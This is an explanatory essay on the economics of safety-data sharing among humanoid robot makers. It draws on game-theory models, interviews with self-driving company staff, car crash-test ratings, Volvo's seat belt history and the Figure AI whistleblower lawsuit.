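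Severe injuries are too rare to show whether labs' robots are similar enough for their data to be pooled. Ten labs with no injuries have identical records, whether or not their robots are equally safe. The evidence has to come from engineering and from more frequent events, such as falls. If the labs count falls in the same way and one lab's robots fall five times as often as the rest, its hours shouldn't go into a common pool for estimating injuries from falls. Weight, height and walking speed also matter, because they affect how hard a robot hits someone. The floor, the task and how close people stand matter too, so a thousand hours on a stage are very little evidence of how safe a robot would be in a warehouse.

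How similar robots must be for their data to be worth pooling also depends on the hazard. A vulnerable radio module may be shared by robots that look nothing alike, while robots that look almost identical may run learned models that misjudge different objects. Pooling data on "falls of two-legged robots of 50 to 80 kilograms on wet floors" therefore makes more sense than pooling data on "accidents involving humanoids", although each narrower category contains fewer operating hours and takes longer to yield a result.

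Sharing a hazard warning requires much less similarity between machines than sharing an injury rate. If one lab reports that its robot fell when told to stop mid-step, a rival can run the same test on its own machine within days. The warning is useful whether the rival's robot falls more often, less often or not at all. United's near miss would have been worth knowing about at TWA even if the two airlines had flown different aircraft with very different accident rates, because both had to fly over the same mountain.

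A neutral body could hold each lab's incident rates separately and publish only the average. It could warn a lab whose robots fell far more often than the others', much as ASIAS lets an airline compare itself with the norm. But buyers would see only the average, so they would not know which robot to avoid.

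## Why labs keep safety knowledge to themselves

A neutral body can compare labs' records only if the labs hand them over. Two premises in the debate are that labs share too little when left alone, and that they invest in safety because they keep the returns. Economists have modelled both ideas, and researchers have asked people at self-driving companies why their employers keep crash data private.

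### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs make similar humanoids, and each has found a hazard that the other has missed. Each must decide whether to tell the other. A lab that shares its finding loses, say, $3 million because it gives up part of its lead, while its rival gains $2 million by fixing its own robot sooner. Each shared finding also makes accidents rarer across the industry, which reassures buyers and insurers and is worth $2 million to each lab.

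If both labs share, each loses 3, gains 2 from its rival's finding and gains 4 from the lower risk (2 for each finding shared), for a net gain of 3. If only one shares, it loses 3 and gains 2, for a net loss of 1, while its rival gains 4.

| | Lost lead of 3 | Lost lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs share | 3 each | 5 each |
| Only one shares | −1 for the sharer, 4 for the other | 1 for the sharer, 4 for the other |
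| Neither shares | 0 each | 0 each |

If sharing loses a lab a lead worth 3, the lab does better by keeping its safety knowledge to itself, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival shares, and 0 instead of −1 if the rival doesn't. Both labs therefore keep quiet and get 0, although each would get 3 if both shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the lost lead is worth only 1, sharing is better in both cases, because the lab gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival shares and 1 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't.

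More generally, let C be the cost of the lost lead, R the gain to each lab from lower industry-wide risk, and G the value of the finding to the rival. A lab deciding for itself shares if

R > C

but both labs would be better off sharing whenever

2R + G > C

If R and G are both 2, the labs miss an opportunity whenever C is between 2 and 6. G doesn't appear in the first condition, so a lab has no more reason to share a finding that would save its rival a lot of money than one that would save its rival little.

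The value of C depends on what a lab shares. A lab loses almost nothing by publishing an injury limit, so it may do so without persuasion. For the warehouse robot's new controller, C could be well above 6, in which case even two labs acting together would prefer to keep their designs private. Most hazard findings and incident records probably fall in between, where labs would all gain if they shared, but they don't. The loss from not sharing grows with the number of labs. If there were ten labs and the numbers stayed the same, a lab that kept a finding to itself would be better off by 1 and leave the other nine worse off by 36 in total.

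One way out of the dilemma is for the rival to pay for the finding. Any price between 1 and 4 would leave both labs better off, but the rival can't judge what a finding is worth until it has heard it, and by then it no longer needs to pay. Another way is to share findings through a pool open only to labs that contribute their own, which would make the findings a club good. Each of the two labs would then choose between contributing for a payoff of 3 and withholding for a payoff of 0.

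Repeated dealings between labs could also encourage sharing. Suppose labs make new findings every year, and if one lab withholds a finding, its rival permanently stops sharing with it. The lab that withholds gains an extra 1 once and loses 3 in every later year. Withholding is worthwhile only if the lab values each year at less than a quarter of the year before, as a start-up about to run out of money might. But a lab hiding a hazard looks just like a lab that hasn't found one. Hiding would be harder in a pool that collected routine sensor logs than in one that relied on labs to report their own discoveries.

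Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe a similar choice in a form that allows for doubt about the other side. The three researchers, then at OpenAI, were writing about whether AI companies would spend enough on safety if they expected their rivals to do the same, but their formula also works for sharing. A company cooperates if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

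Here p is how likely the company thinks the other is to cooperate. The company's payoff is a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if only the other does, and d if neither does.

With the payoffs from the first game, the left side is 4p − 1 and the right side is 4p. The left is always smaller, so even a lab that is certain its rival will share does better by keeping quiet. Trust matters when two labs' information is worth more together than apart. For example, several labs that pool their operating hours can show within months what one lab would need years to show. If pooling adds 2 to each lab's payoff when both share, the left side becomes 6p − 1, and a lab should share if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. Meetings and site visits that build trust may therefore do more to encourage labs to pool data than to share single hazard findings.

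In the formula, a company either cooperates or doesn't. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies cooperate to different degrees, and that it may be unclear whether a company has kept an agreement. For example, a robot maker could report every fall but leave out the floor surface and the software version, and still claim to have shared its records.

### When caution costs time

A lab racing its rivals has reason to keep its safety knowledge to itself and to take risks. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race to build the first powerful AI, in which caution slows a team down. They suggest that the model could also apply to other technologies where being first brings a large advantage.

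Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The model also includes "enmity", *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing. When *e* is 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to succeed, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses

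*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams choose full safety, and the risk with five teams drops to 60%.

Disaster also becomes more likely when teams can see each other's capabilities. For the two teams in the first example, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader can then be only as cautious as its lead allows, which isn't very cautious in a close race. The information in the model is about who is ahead, so this result isn't an argument against sharing findings about hazards. Some robot data, such as a fleet's operating hours, would reveal both who is ahead and what can go wrong, which is a reason for a neutral body to hold the hours and show rivals only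 the rates.

The model's link between caution and speed fits robotics well. Agility keeps all its Digit robots behind barriers while it develops one that can work without them, and a less careful rival could reach customers for that kind of robot first. The model also assumes that one team wins and only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits robotics badly, because several companies sell thousands of humanoids a year and any of them could injure someone. A lead also seems insecure, since makers' market shares change so much within months.

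Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but concede that latecomers often do better, partly because they can use the leader's research. If the humanoid market works that way, labs will have less reason to rush and more reason to guard what they know.

They also consider why drug companies, which gain a lot from being quick to market, don't generally race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers have made it expensive to sell unsafe products. Humanoid makers face courts and customers too, but unlike a new drug, a humanoid can go on sale in the US without a regulator approving its safety.

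### Whether sharing labs would spend less on safety

The other premise, that labs invest because they keep the returns, implies that sharing would reduce investment. Two models of computer security give conflicting answers on whether it would. Both date from the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging rival companies to share what they knew about break-ins to their systems.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each weigh spending on protection against the expected loss from a break-in. In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of knowledge from the other firm protects as well as a dollar of the firm's own spending. If each firm would spend $10 million working alone, and each now shares half of what it learns, each spends about $6.7 million and receives about $3.3 million worth of help. Each firm is then as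 secure as it would have been alone, but spends a third less.

Now suppose one firm stops sharing its findings but still receives its partner's. The partner must go back to spending $10 million, while the free rider gets half the value of that work and needs to spend only $5 million itself. The partner is then tempted to stop sharing too. Gordon and colleagues show that without an added incentive, firms that can choose how much to share end up sharing nothing. In this model, sharing doesn't reduce a firm's lead over its rival or risk a leak, so free riding alone is enough to stop firms from sharing.

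In the model, firms do spend less when they share, but they aren't necessarily less secure. The two firms may know different things, as when one lab knows how to prevent falls and another knows how to soften them. By one of the paper's formulas for this kind of case, if a break-in costs 100 and the firms share three quarters of what they learn, each firm's spending drops from 9 to 4 and its chance of a break-in falls from 10% to 5%.

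With another formula, the firms cut spending so much that security gets slightly worse. Spending falls from 1.70 to 1.56, and the chance of a break-in rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits, because it saves more than the extra risk costs it. But when a robot injures someone, that person bears much of the loss, so an arrangement that saved the makers money could leave workers worse off.

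Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a different conclusion about investment because they bring in customers. In their model, two firms with competing products first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. In slightly simplified notation, these choices shift the demand for a firm's product by

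B = *t* − *k* × *t*′ + *d* × *t*′ × *s*′ − *g*

Here *t* is the firm's investment, *t*′ is its rival's, and *s*′ is the fraction of its information that the rival shares. *k* measures how strongly the rival's investment draws customers away, *d* measures how much the rival's sharing reassures the firm's customers, and *g* is what the firm loses if its disclosures leak.

As long as *k* is small, when one firm shares or invests more, the other does too. A firm gains from helping its rival because a rival with a stronger product has less need to cut prices, so both can charge more. Customers therefore pay for some of the benefit. The effect is strongest when the products are close substitutes, so in this model fierce competitors share more than distant ones. Larger firms also share more because their investment earns a return on more sales. That would be useful in robotics, where the biggest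 makers have the most data and the least need for other firms' data.

If *d* is negative, however, meaning that one firm's sharing lowers demand for the other's product, neither firm shares anything. For now, *d* is probably small in robotics, because most of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 went to entertainment, research and data collection, and many of those buyers may never learn whether a maker belongs to a safety pool. It could even be negative if reports of one robot's falls made buyers nervous about all humanoids. Gordon and colleagues' model, which leaves customers out, may be the better guide until more buyers ask about safety.

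The *g* in the formula is based on real cases. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that in 2003 the security firm NGSS broke off relations with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws. NGSS had told CERT about weaknesses it had found and accused the centre of passing them to others, including potential competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems program and posted the details to a public mailing list. Before sending any reports, a robotics lab would want to know who could read them.

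### What employees of self-driving companies say

For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees who handled data at twelve organisations developing self-driving vehicles. They held the interviews by video in 2023, and each lasted 50 to 90 minutes. Half of the interviewees worked for carmakers or suppliers, and half for specialists in automated driving. Most were engineers or researchers, and all had about five years' experience or more. Two members of the team coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes. The team then mapped how the data each interviewee handled moved from collection to use.

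All twelve could see the benefits of sharing. One complained that so many self-driving cars in the San Francisco Bay Area collect the same data over and over. They did not consider privacy the main obstacle, since most already blurred the faces of people on the street. The researchers suspect that companies sometimes use privacy as an excuse for not sharing.

The first of the two main barriers was that crash data reveal how a company works. The events a company chooses to record show what it considers dangerous. One team had learned to search for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist is likely to be there after a serious collision. The data's format and labels give clues about the company's sensors and machine-learning models, sometimes including unreleased prototypes. A collection of failures also shows rivals where the company's cars are weakest and may show who was legally at fault.

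The second barrier was that the employees regarded safety knowledge as private property, even though they considered road safety a public good. One called data "the new gold" because the first company to develop a solution is the first to reach the market. The work of labelling data helps to explain this attitude. People have to go through raw recordings and mark which moments were dangerous and why, and one company built an in-house team of 600 to 700 people to do this. Outsiders would struggle to use its data without the labels, so to make the data useful to them, the company would have to give away the part that was expensive to produce.

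In terms of the two-lab game, these employees believe that C is high, but they may be overestimating it. Many thought their own company was ahead in some important kind of data work, but they had worked mainly with that company's data and couldn't easily compare. One said, "Everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage." Kelley (2025) reports in *Why companies don't share AV crash data* that Sandhaus had expected the companies to have much more in common, but each had its own home-grown data set, and they shared little knowledge. If their data and knowledge differ this much, the companies could learn a lot from each other, but data built around one company's sensors might be hard for another to use.

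Several proposed remedies would let companies share the lesson of a crash without sharing the data. A company could describe the situation that led to the crash but withhold the video and sensor readings. For the warehouse robot, "a stop request in mid-step on a wet floor" would give rivals most of what they need to test their own machines and reveal very little about the maker's software. This approach lowers C without lowering G much, and it probably has the best chance of working in robotics.

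The researchers also suggest a simulated city where every company's software would have to handle the same difficult situations. Qian Yang, one of them, told Kelley that companies might volunteer test cases their own cars had probably passed. Those cases would help rivals, but they would leave out dangers the company had found and not yet solved, which rivals most need to hear about.

Another proposal is to give universities limited data for particular safety questions and have them publish what they learn. Some interviewees said they would be more willing to share with academics than with competitors. One interviewee's company was working on federated learning, in which several companies train a shared model on their own data without handing the data over. The researchers also want policymakers to help with the cost of collecting data and to distinguish safety-essential knowledge, which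 companies should share, from design insights, which they could keep. That distinction would be difficult to draw because, according to the interviewees, the same recordings contain both.

Twelve interviews can show that these motives exist but not how common they are. Sandhaus and colleagues found participants through their own professional networks, so people willing to talk about secretive work may be overrepresented. The views they heard were also Western, although China makes most of the world's humanoids. The interviews took place in a year of layoffs at Waymo and cuts to Cruise's fleet, which may have made employees more protective. Most interviewees were technical staff, so their accounts are good evidence of what crash data reveal but weaker evidence of why executives and lawyers refuse to release the data.

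Some of the findings should apply to robotics better than others. Humanoids that run on learned models pose the same problem, since records of their failures show what a lab's training data lacked. Labs can often explain faults in balance or an emergency stop more easily without exposing a model. They may therefore be most secretive about the failures that are hardest for outsiders to discover.

### Lawsuits, trade secrets and customers

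Legal liability gives labs reasons both to be careful and to keep quiet. Askell and colleagues count it among the main forces that stop companies from neglecting safety, because a company that may have to pay for injuries gains less from that neglect. But liability also makes written warnings risky. During the discovery stage of a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. If a lab wrote to its rivals that a stop request could topple its robot, a worker injured by a later fall could use the letter to show that the lab had known of the danger.

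Silence protects a lab only partly, because its internal records are also open to discovery. But an injured worker's lawyers can learn from a shared warning what to look for in those records. Labs that receive the warning also take on a risk, since they can no longer claim ignorance if their own robots fall in the same way. Federal rules of evidence generally prevent a plaintiff from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the original design was at fault, but they don't give the same protection to a warning written before the accident. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a lab to fix the fault without disclosing it.

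Removing liability altogether would encourage labs to share safety information, but would weaken one of their reasons to be careful. A robotics scheme could copy the compromise in aviation's confidential reporting system, protecting a lab's report while leaving the lab liable for any injury.

Trade-secret law gives labs a more direct reason to stay silent. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Even knowledge of what doesn't work can qualify, so a lab might claim protection for an expensive discovery about how its robot fails. Publishing the information permanently ends that protection, but sharing it under a confidentiality agreement usually doesn't, which makes it easier for labs to share within a closed group than with the public.

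A company can also patent a design and let others use it. Sandhaus and colleagues mention that Volvo did this with its seat belt, for free. But a patent doesn't help a lab that wants to warn its rivals about a hazard, since there is no invention to protect.

Some of the information isn't the lab's to share. A humanoid robot in a warehouse records the layout, the goods and the people working there, and the customer may not want competitors or regulators to see any of it. The interviews provide some evidence that business partners discourage sharing. Carmakers sometimes advised companies working with them to hold on to data whose value was still unclear. Employees also feared that drivers would withdraw permission to collect data if recordings could show them looking at their phones. A customer whose staff had switched off a robot's safety sensor would have a similar reason to object.

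Sharing records of falls without identifying the site costs money. A lab would have to find each fall in its logs, record the floor surface and the task, and remove anything that identified the site. A large maker can spread that cost over thousands of robots, while a small lab might need to take engineers away from fixing the fault that caused the falls. Lawyers might also have to check that the exchange complied with competition law.

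Robot makers' public behaviour is consistent with these motives, but it can't show which of them matters most. Melonee Wise, who complained about the industry's silence on safety, was an executive at one of its companies. Agility disclosed Digit's falls while explaining how later versions had solved the problem. By then the admission did the company little harm and made the new robot look better. If a sharing scheme let labs wait until their own repairs were ready, more of them would probably take part, but their rivals' robots would keep falling in the meantime.

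## When safety works as a selling point

Agility used Digit's falls to advertise the next version. People who want labs to compete on safety hope more makers will improve their robots, tell customers about it, and win orders. This works only if buyers can recognise the safer robot and will pay for it. Cars are the best test of this, because carmakers have competed on safety for decades and researchers have measured the results.

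### Who would pay for a safer robot

Competition raises safety only if buyers know how safe each robot is and care about it. Someone must also be able to check the makers' claims, because otherwise a careless maker can advertise the same safety as a careful one. And the people a robot might hurt must either be its buyers or be able to hold the buyers to account.

Suppose a better balancing controller adds $3,000 to the cost of a robot and halves the chance that the robot will severely injure someone during its working life, from 1% to 0.5%. If a severe injury costs $1 million, the controller prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so it is worth having. But the most that a self-interested buyer would pay for it is

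extra price = *b* × *s* × *H*

Here *H* is the expected harm prevented ($5,000), *s* is the share of that harm that would fall on the buyer, and *b* is how much of the claimed improvement the buyer believes. The values of *b* and *s* below are invented for illustration.

| Person at risk | Buyer | *b* | *s* | Most the buyer would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | Warehouse operator | 0.9 | 0.8 | $3,600 |
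| Family member | The family | 0.4 | 1.0 | $2,000 |
| Passer-by in a shop | The shop | 0.9 | 0.3 | $1,350 |

The warehouse operator is the controller's only buyer and can check most of the maker's claims before ordering fifty robots. If a robot hurts a worker, the operator faces an inspection, lost working time and higher insurance premiums, although workers' compensation laws usually limit what an injured employee can recover from an employer.

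The family would suffer nearly all the harm itself and probably cares more about safety than any company does. But it can't test the robot by staging falls at home, and other people's experience won't help much. Even if 1% of robots severely injure someone, 99 families in 100 will have no such accident and can honestly recommend the robot to their friends.

Better information would help the family but not the passer-by, who has no say in which robot the shop buys. The shop pays for an injury only if the injured person sues successfully or the news drives customers away, so it may turn down a worthwhile safeguard even when it knows exactly how well the safeguard works.

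A maker can sometimes give buyers reason to believe its safety claims by backing them with money. Suppose it promised to pay for every severe injury its robots caused. The promise would cost an average of $10,000 per robot without the better controller and $5,000 with it. Even after spending $3,000 per robot on the controller, the careful maker would spend $2,000 less per robot than a careless one that made the same promise. But a start-up's guarantee is worth little if the company goes bankrupt before the injury happens, so an insurer would probably have to back it.

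### How crash tests turned safety into a score

Car buyers used to be in much the same position as the family, because they couldn't see in a showroom how a car's frame would fold in a collision. The US government began crashing new cars and publishing the results in the late 1970s. IIHS, the insurers' research institute, started its own tests in 1995. In its first test, 40% of a car's front hit a barrier at 40 mph, and the institute rated each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

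Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, has awarded cars up to five stars since 1997. The stars measure safety beyond what the law requires. A car that merely meets the legal requirements gets none, according to *How does Euro NCAP contribute to road safety?*, an explainer from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV.

Good safety ratings can increase car sales. IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013) describes surveys of dealers after the institute introduced a harder frontal test. Volvo dealers reported selling 41% more S60s in the week after the car earned a good rating than in the week before. Reported sales of Subaru's Forester, also rated good, rose 14%, while those of the Jeep Patriot, rated poor, fell only 2%. These figures are dealers' own reports over very short periods, collected by the institute that publishes the ratings.

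*Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race* (Duong and Scott, 2025) gives a better estimate, based on new cars registered in Texas from 2014 to 2019. IIHS changes the criteria for its Top Safety Pick award every year, so a car can win in one year when another with the same test results doesn't win in a different year. Duong and Scott used those changes to separate the award's effect from other reasons winning cars might sell well, such as being better built. They found that an award raised demand for a model by about 11%, which would take a typical model's market share from 0.6% to about 0.66%. Some of the gain may come from dealers advertising the award, but the carmaker profits either way.

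Carmakers responded by redesigning their cars. The harder frontal test, the small overlap test, involves only a quarter of the car's width, so the impact misses most of the structure that would normally absorb it. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles within four years of the test's introduction in 2012, and nearly three quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. The institute dropped its roof-strength test in 2022 because nearly every vehicle was earning the top rating.

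It is harder to work out how many lives this saved. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, put the number at 48,352 in the United States from 1999 to 2024. For each test and year, they calculated

lives saved = *F* × *E* × (*G* − *G*₀) / (1 − *E* × *G*)

*F* is the number of people who died that year in the relevant kind of crash. *E* is how much lower the death rate was in vehicles rated good than in the rest. *G* is the share of rated vehicles on the road that were rated good, and *G*₀ is that share in the starting year. Suppose 1,000 people died in side crashes in a year when the share of good vehicles had risen from 20% to 90%. For people wearing seat belts, *E* was 0.47 in the side test, so the formula gives about 570 lives saved, meaning that about 1,570 people would have died if the cars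 hadn't improved.

The formula treats all of the improvement as an effect of the ratings, although carmakers would surely have made some of it anyway. To reduce this problem, the team counted only vehicles with frontal airbags and, once federal rules called for them, side airbags and electronic stability control. They did not adjust for driver age or vehicle weight, and cautious drivers may be more likely to choose cars with good ratings. The three researchers work for the institute whose programme they evaluated.

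Earlier studies that did make such adjustments found an effect in the same direction, but its size varied a lot. Schumacher and colleagues report that drivers of cars rated good in the side test were 70% less likely to die in a side crash than drivers of cars rated poor. For the small overlap test, the difference in frontal crashes was only 12%. In Europe, *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) found that star ratings predicted severe and fatal injuries in collisions between cars, but not minor injuries.

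Regulation is the main rival explanation for safer cars. Ward, in *Crashing Cars To Save Lives*, credits the crash tests that EU law has required since 1998 with halving deaths among vehicle occupants, and adds that carmakers strongly opposed them. Ward headed Global NCAP, which promotes crash ratings worldwide, so he had no obvious reason to overstate the law's effect. The US regulator has estimated that vehicle safety technology of all kinds saved 40,348 lives in 2019, about half of them through seat belts. Schumacher's figure works out at about 1,900 lives a year. Ratings probably did make cars safer, but basic equipment that the law came to require made a much larger difference.

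The ratings also needed funding. A crash score is a public good, and no carmaker would want to pay for tests that might favour a rival. Insurers save money on claims whichever company's cars improve, and they have given the institute about $600 million over the years. Robot insurers could have the same interest once there are enough robots and claims to justify the expense.

### Passengers and pedestrians

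Carmakers improved what the tests measured. IIHS ran the small overlap test with the dummy and the barrier on the driver's side, because every car has a driver. In 2016 it crashed seven small SUVs with good ratings on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough to earn a good rating. In the worst, a Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed 13 inches further into the cabin than on the driver's side, and the door came open. Some of the SUVs looked the same on both sides even with their bumper covers off, so a careful buyer could not have spotted the difference.

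IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly, and it introduced a passenger-side test in 2017. A humanoid maker whose robot had to pass a test for falling forwards would be similarly tempted to neglect falls to the side.

Protection for pedestrians lagged behind protection for passengers for many years. Euro NCAP scored pedestrian protection from the beginning, but separately from its star rating for occupants. In 1997, 30% of the cars it tested earned one star for pedestrians and 70% earned two. The study *Pedestrian injury severity in real life crashes* suggests that those early scores owed more to coincidence than to engineering. Ten years later, only 19% had reached three stars. An archived page from the European Commission's *Car safety* guide calls the industry's response on pedestrians "very poor". It also quotes Fiat's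 chief executive praising Euro NCAP for changing what consumers want.

Pedestrian protection scores improved after Euro NCAP introduced an overall rating that included them in 2009. The average rose from 16.8 points that year to 19.1 in 2010, and from 2012 a car needed at least 21 to earn five stars. New legislation also encouraged better pedestrian protection, so the rating explains only part of the improvement. Higher scores do seem to mean less severe injuries in real crashes. *The correlation between pedestrian injury severity in real-life crashes and Euro NCAP* found that where the speed limit was 50 km/h or less, pedestrians hit by two-star cars had a 17% lower average risk of permanent impairment than those hit by one-star cars.

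The overall car rating worked by tying strangers' safety to something buyers already wanted. A parent who insists on five stars to protect their own children also pays for a bonnet that does less harm to other people's children in a collision. A robot rating could do the same if the top score were withheld from any robot that protects its operator well but would injure a child who wandered into its path.

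More accurate information for buyers can make other people less safe. A heavy car protects its occupants but endangers those in the car it hits. In Duong and Scott's data, an extra 1,000 pounds on the other vehicle raised the risk of a death by about 31%. Crash ratings don't account for weight, because the frontal tests simulate a collision between two cars of equal weight. Duong and Scott calculate that if the ratings included weight, buyers would respond to a 100-pound rise in the average car's weight by choosing a car about 7 pounds heavier, and the extra deaths could cost up to $215 million. A shop might similarly prefer a heavy humanoid that is hard to knock over, although it would do more damage if it fell on someone.

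### The truth about Volvo's seat belt

Volvo is the usual example of a company that shared a safety design and still sold cars on their safety. In the popular story, it invented the three-point seat belt in 1959 and opened the patent to every carmaker because the belt had "more value as a free life saving tool" than as a source of profit. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction traced that quotation to a 2013 article on a British car website, not to Volvo in 1959.

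The main point of the story seems to be true. Nils Bohlin developed the belt at Volvo, which applied for a Swedish patent in 1958 and received an American one in 1962. Retellings that say Volvo decided not to patent the belt, such as Iowa DOT's *Roadside chat 3 point seat belt win* (2024), are therefore wrong. It is less clear when rivals could start using it. Volvo Cars wrote in 2009 that it had made the patent available "immediately", whereas Lemelson-MIT's short biography *Nils Bohlin* puts the decision around 1963. Both accounts were written long after the event.

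The biggest error in the popular story is that Volvo invented the three-point belt. A Y-shaped one already existed, and the Swedish Intellectual Property Office was unsure whether Bohlin's V-shaped version was new enough to patent, according to its *Life-saving invention*. Another Swedish firm had applied for a patent on a three-point belt in 1957. It lost that patent in 1965, when a competitor showed that Saab's rally cars had used such belts earlier, according to *Why not to wear a seatbelt?*, a company history by the seat belt maker Autoliv. Volvo's patent may therefore have been less valuable than the popular story implies, because rivals could have challenged it or used a slightly different belt.

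Much of the earlier work came from a customer, the Swedish state power company Vattenfall. In the 1950s it was counting its employees' accidents and noticed a sharp rise in those on the road. It asked its vehicle suppliers for seat belts, but they showed little interest, arguing that belts would make motorists think driving was dangerous. Two Vattenfall engineers then developed a diagonal belt, partly by dropping cars from a crane with dummies inside. Vattenfall says that Volvo's belt grew out of this research. It has an interest in claiming the credit, but Autoliv also writes that the concept didn't originate at Volvo, and Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* now describes Bohlin as perfecting a prototype that someone had brought to the company.

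Like the warehouse operator, Vattenfall recorded accidents, employed the people at risk, and bought enough vehicles to give manufacturers a reason to listen. Even so, it could not at first get what it wanted from the market. Private motorists were harder to convince. Volvo's customers were sceptical of the new belt, and Volvo Cars admits that it took until 1967 to persuade them to wear belts in the back.

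This may explain why Volvo had little to lose by opening the patent. If a belt makes a car look dangerous, the only company that fits one is at a disadvantage, which shrinks as rivals fit belts too. In the two-lab game, this means that what Volvo lost by giving up its lead (C) was small and what it gained from wider use (R) was large. Humanoid makers might be in a similar position with a warning light or an audible alarm, which could frighten customers if only one company's robots had it.

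Volvo kept its reputation for safety after sharing the belt. Volvo Cars (2009), in another anniversary text, recalls that Gunnar Engellau, its president in the 1950s, wanted to give the company a distinct profile and chose safety. Volvo was first to make the three-point belt standard, and it went on developing other safeguards that the belt patent didn't cover. More than fifty years later, over half of the Volvo dealers in the IIHS survey said that customers were more likely to bring up the brand's safety after the S60's good rating. This fits the idea that a company can give away one design and still compete on safety, though it doesn't prove that sharing the belt won Volvo any customers.

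Opening the patent didn't lead everyone to use three-point belts either. Vattenfall's diagonal belt remained the standard in Sweden and several other European countries until the mid-1960s. In Germany, only about 60% of people wore seat belts until the government introduced a fine in 1984, which raised the figure to over 90%, according to the German patent office (DPMA) in *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*.

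### Certificates as a sales argument

Robots have no equivalent of a five-star rating, but some buyers of robot arms rely on certificates. The Danish company Universal Robots began selling light collaborative arms in 2008. These arms limit their force and stop when they bump into something, so people can often work beside them without a fence. The German inspection body TÜV NORD certified the arms' safety functions. A small factory with no robotics engineer could show the certificate to its insurer or a workplace inspector, and saved money and floor space if it didn't need a fence.

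The American company Teradyne bought Universal Robots for $285 million in 2015. It is hard to know how much the certificates contributed to that success, because the arms were also relatively cheap and easy to program. But the arms met two of the conditions for competing on safety: an independent body had checked the safety claim, and safety saved the buyer money.

A safety certificate covers only what the inspector examined. The customer still has to assess the whole task, since a robot arm that is harmless when empty can be dangerous when it holds a knife. Certified safety functions don't guarantee computer security either, as shown by flaws in Universal Robots' products that went unrepaired for a long time.

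Makers of walking humanoids would find it harder to follow this example as long as engineers can't certify a stop that depends on balancing software. A 2025 report on humanoid standards from the engineering association IEEE says customers need assurance that a robot will work reliably where they plan to use it. Certificates based on conflicting requirements would give buyers little of that assurance. The report warns that separate standards bodies could issue such requirements, which would slow sales and damage public trust.

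Agility's sales pitch is that each safety milestone opens a new market. This suits its customers, which are mostly companies with their own safety staff. Those staff can inspect the barriers around its Digit robots without understanding the software, but they would struggle to verify a promise of fewer accidents. They will have to take more on trust once the barriers are gone.

### Figure's promised reports and the lawsuit

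Figure AI, a Californian humanoid maker, made a more ambitious public promise. In January 2025 it announced a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety. *Figure AI intends to ship 100,000 humanoids by 2029* (Culverhouse, 2025) reported the centre alongside the company's sales target. Robert Gruendel, Figure's head of product safety, said the centre would test the robot's stability when standing and moving, how well it detected people and pets, and whether its AI behaved safely. He also wanted certification to depend on where a robot works, arguing in the announcement that a sensor that passes a test for offices may not be good enough for a harsh industrial site (heise online, *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*).

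Figure said it would report on this work every quarter, including its test procedures and the fixes for any hazards. "We will summarize our successes and failures," Gruendel wrote, as quoted in Kowatek's *Figure AI details plan to improve humanoid robot safety in the workplace*. On that schedule, Figure would have published about seven reports by December 2026, but none seems to have appeared.

Figure fired Gruendel in September 2025, the same month a funding round valued the company at $39 billion. He sued the company in a federal court in northern California on 21 November. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he says that Figure fired him days after he made his most direct and best-documented safety complaints, and that it had rejected several of his proposals because it was rushing to market.

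Gruendel's complaint makes two allegations that bear on safety as a selling point, one of which concerns the robot. Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower who warned that startup's robots could fracture* (2025), which carries CNBC's report, says that Gruendel warned executives the robots could fracture a human skull. He also said one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Pascal's *The Perils of Accelerationism*, a summary of the complaint written with ChatGPT, gives Gruendel's estimate of the force as more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull.

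The other allegation is that Figure showed prospective investors a detailed safety plan and weakened it after a major funding round, according to Particle's summary of the complaint, *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing*.

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false, KM Journal reports. Gruendel says executives gave him a different reason at the time, a vague change in business direction. He is asking for damages and a jury trial. A year after he filed the suit, there appears to be no public record of a ruling or a settlement, and his allegations remain unproven.

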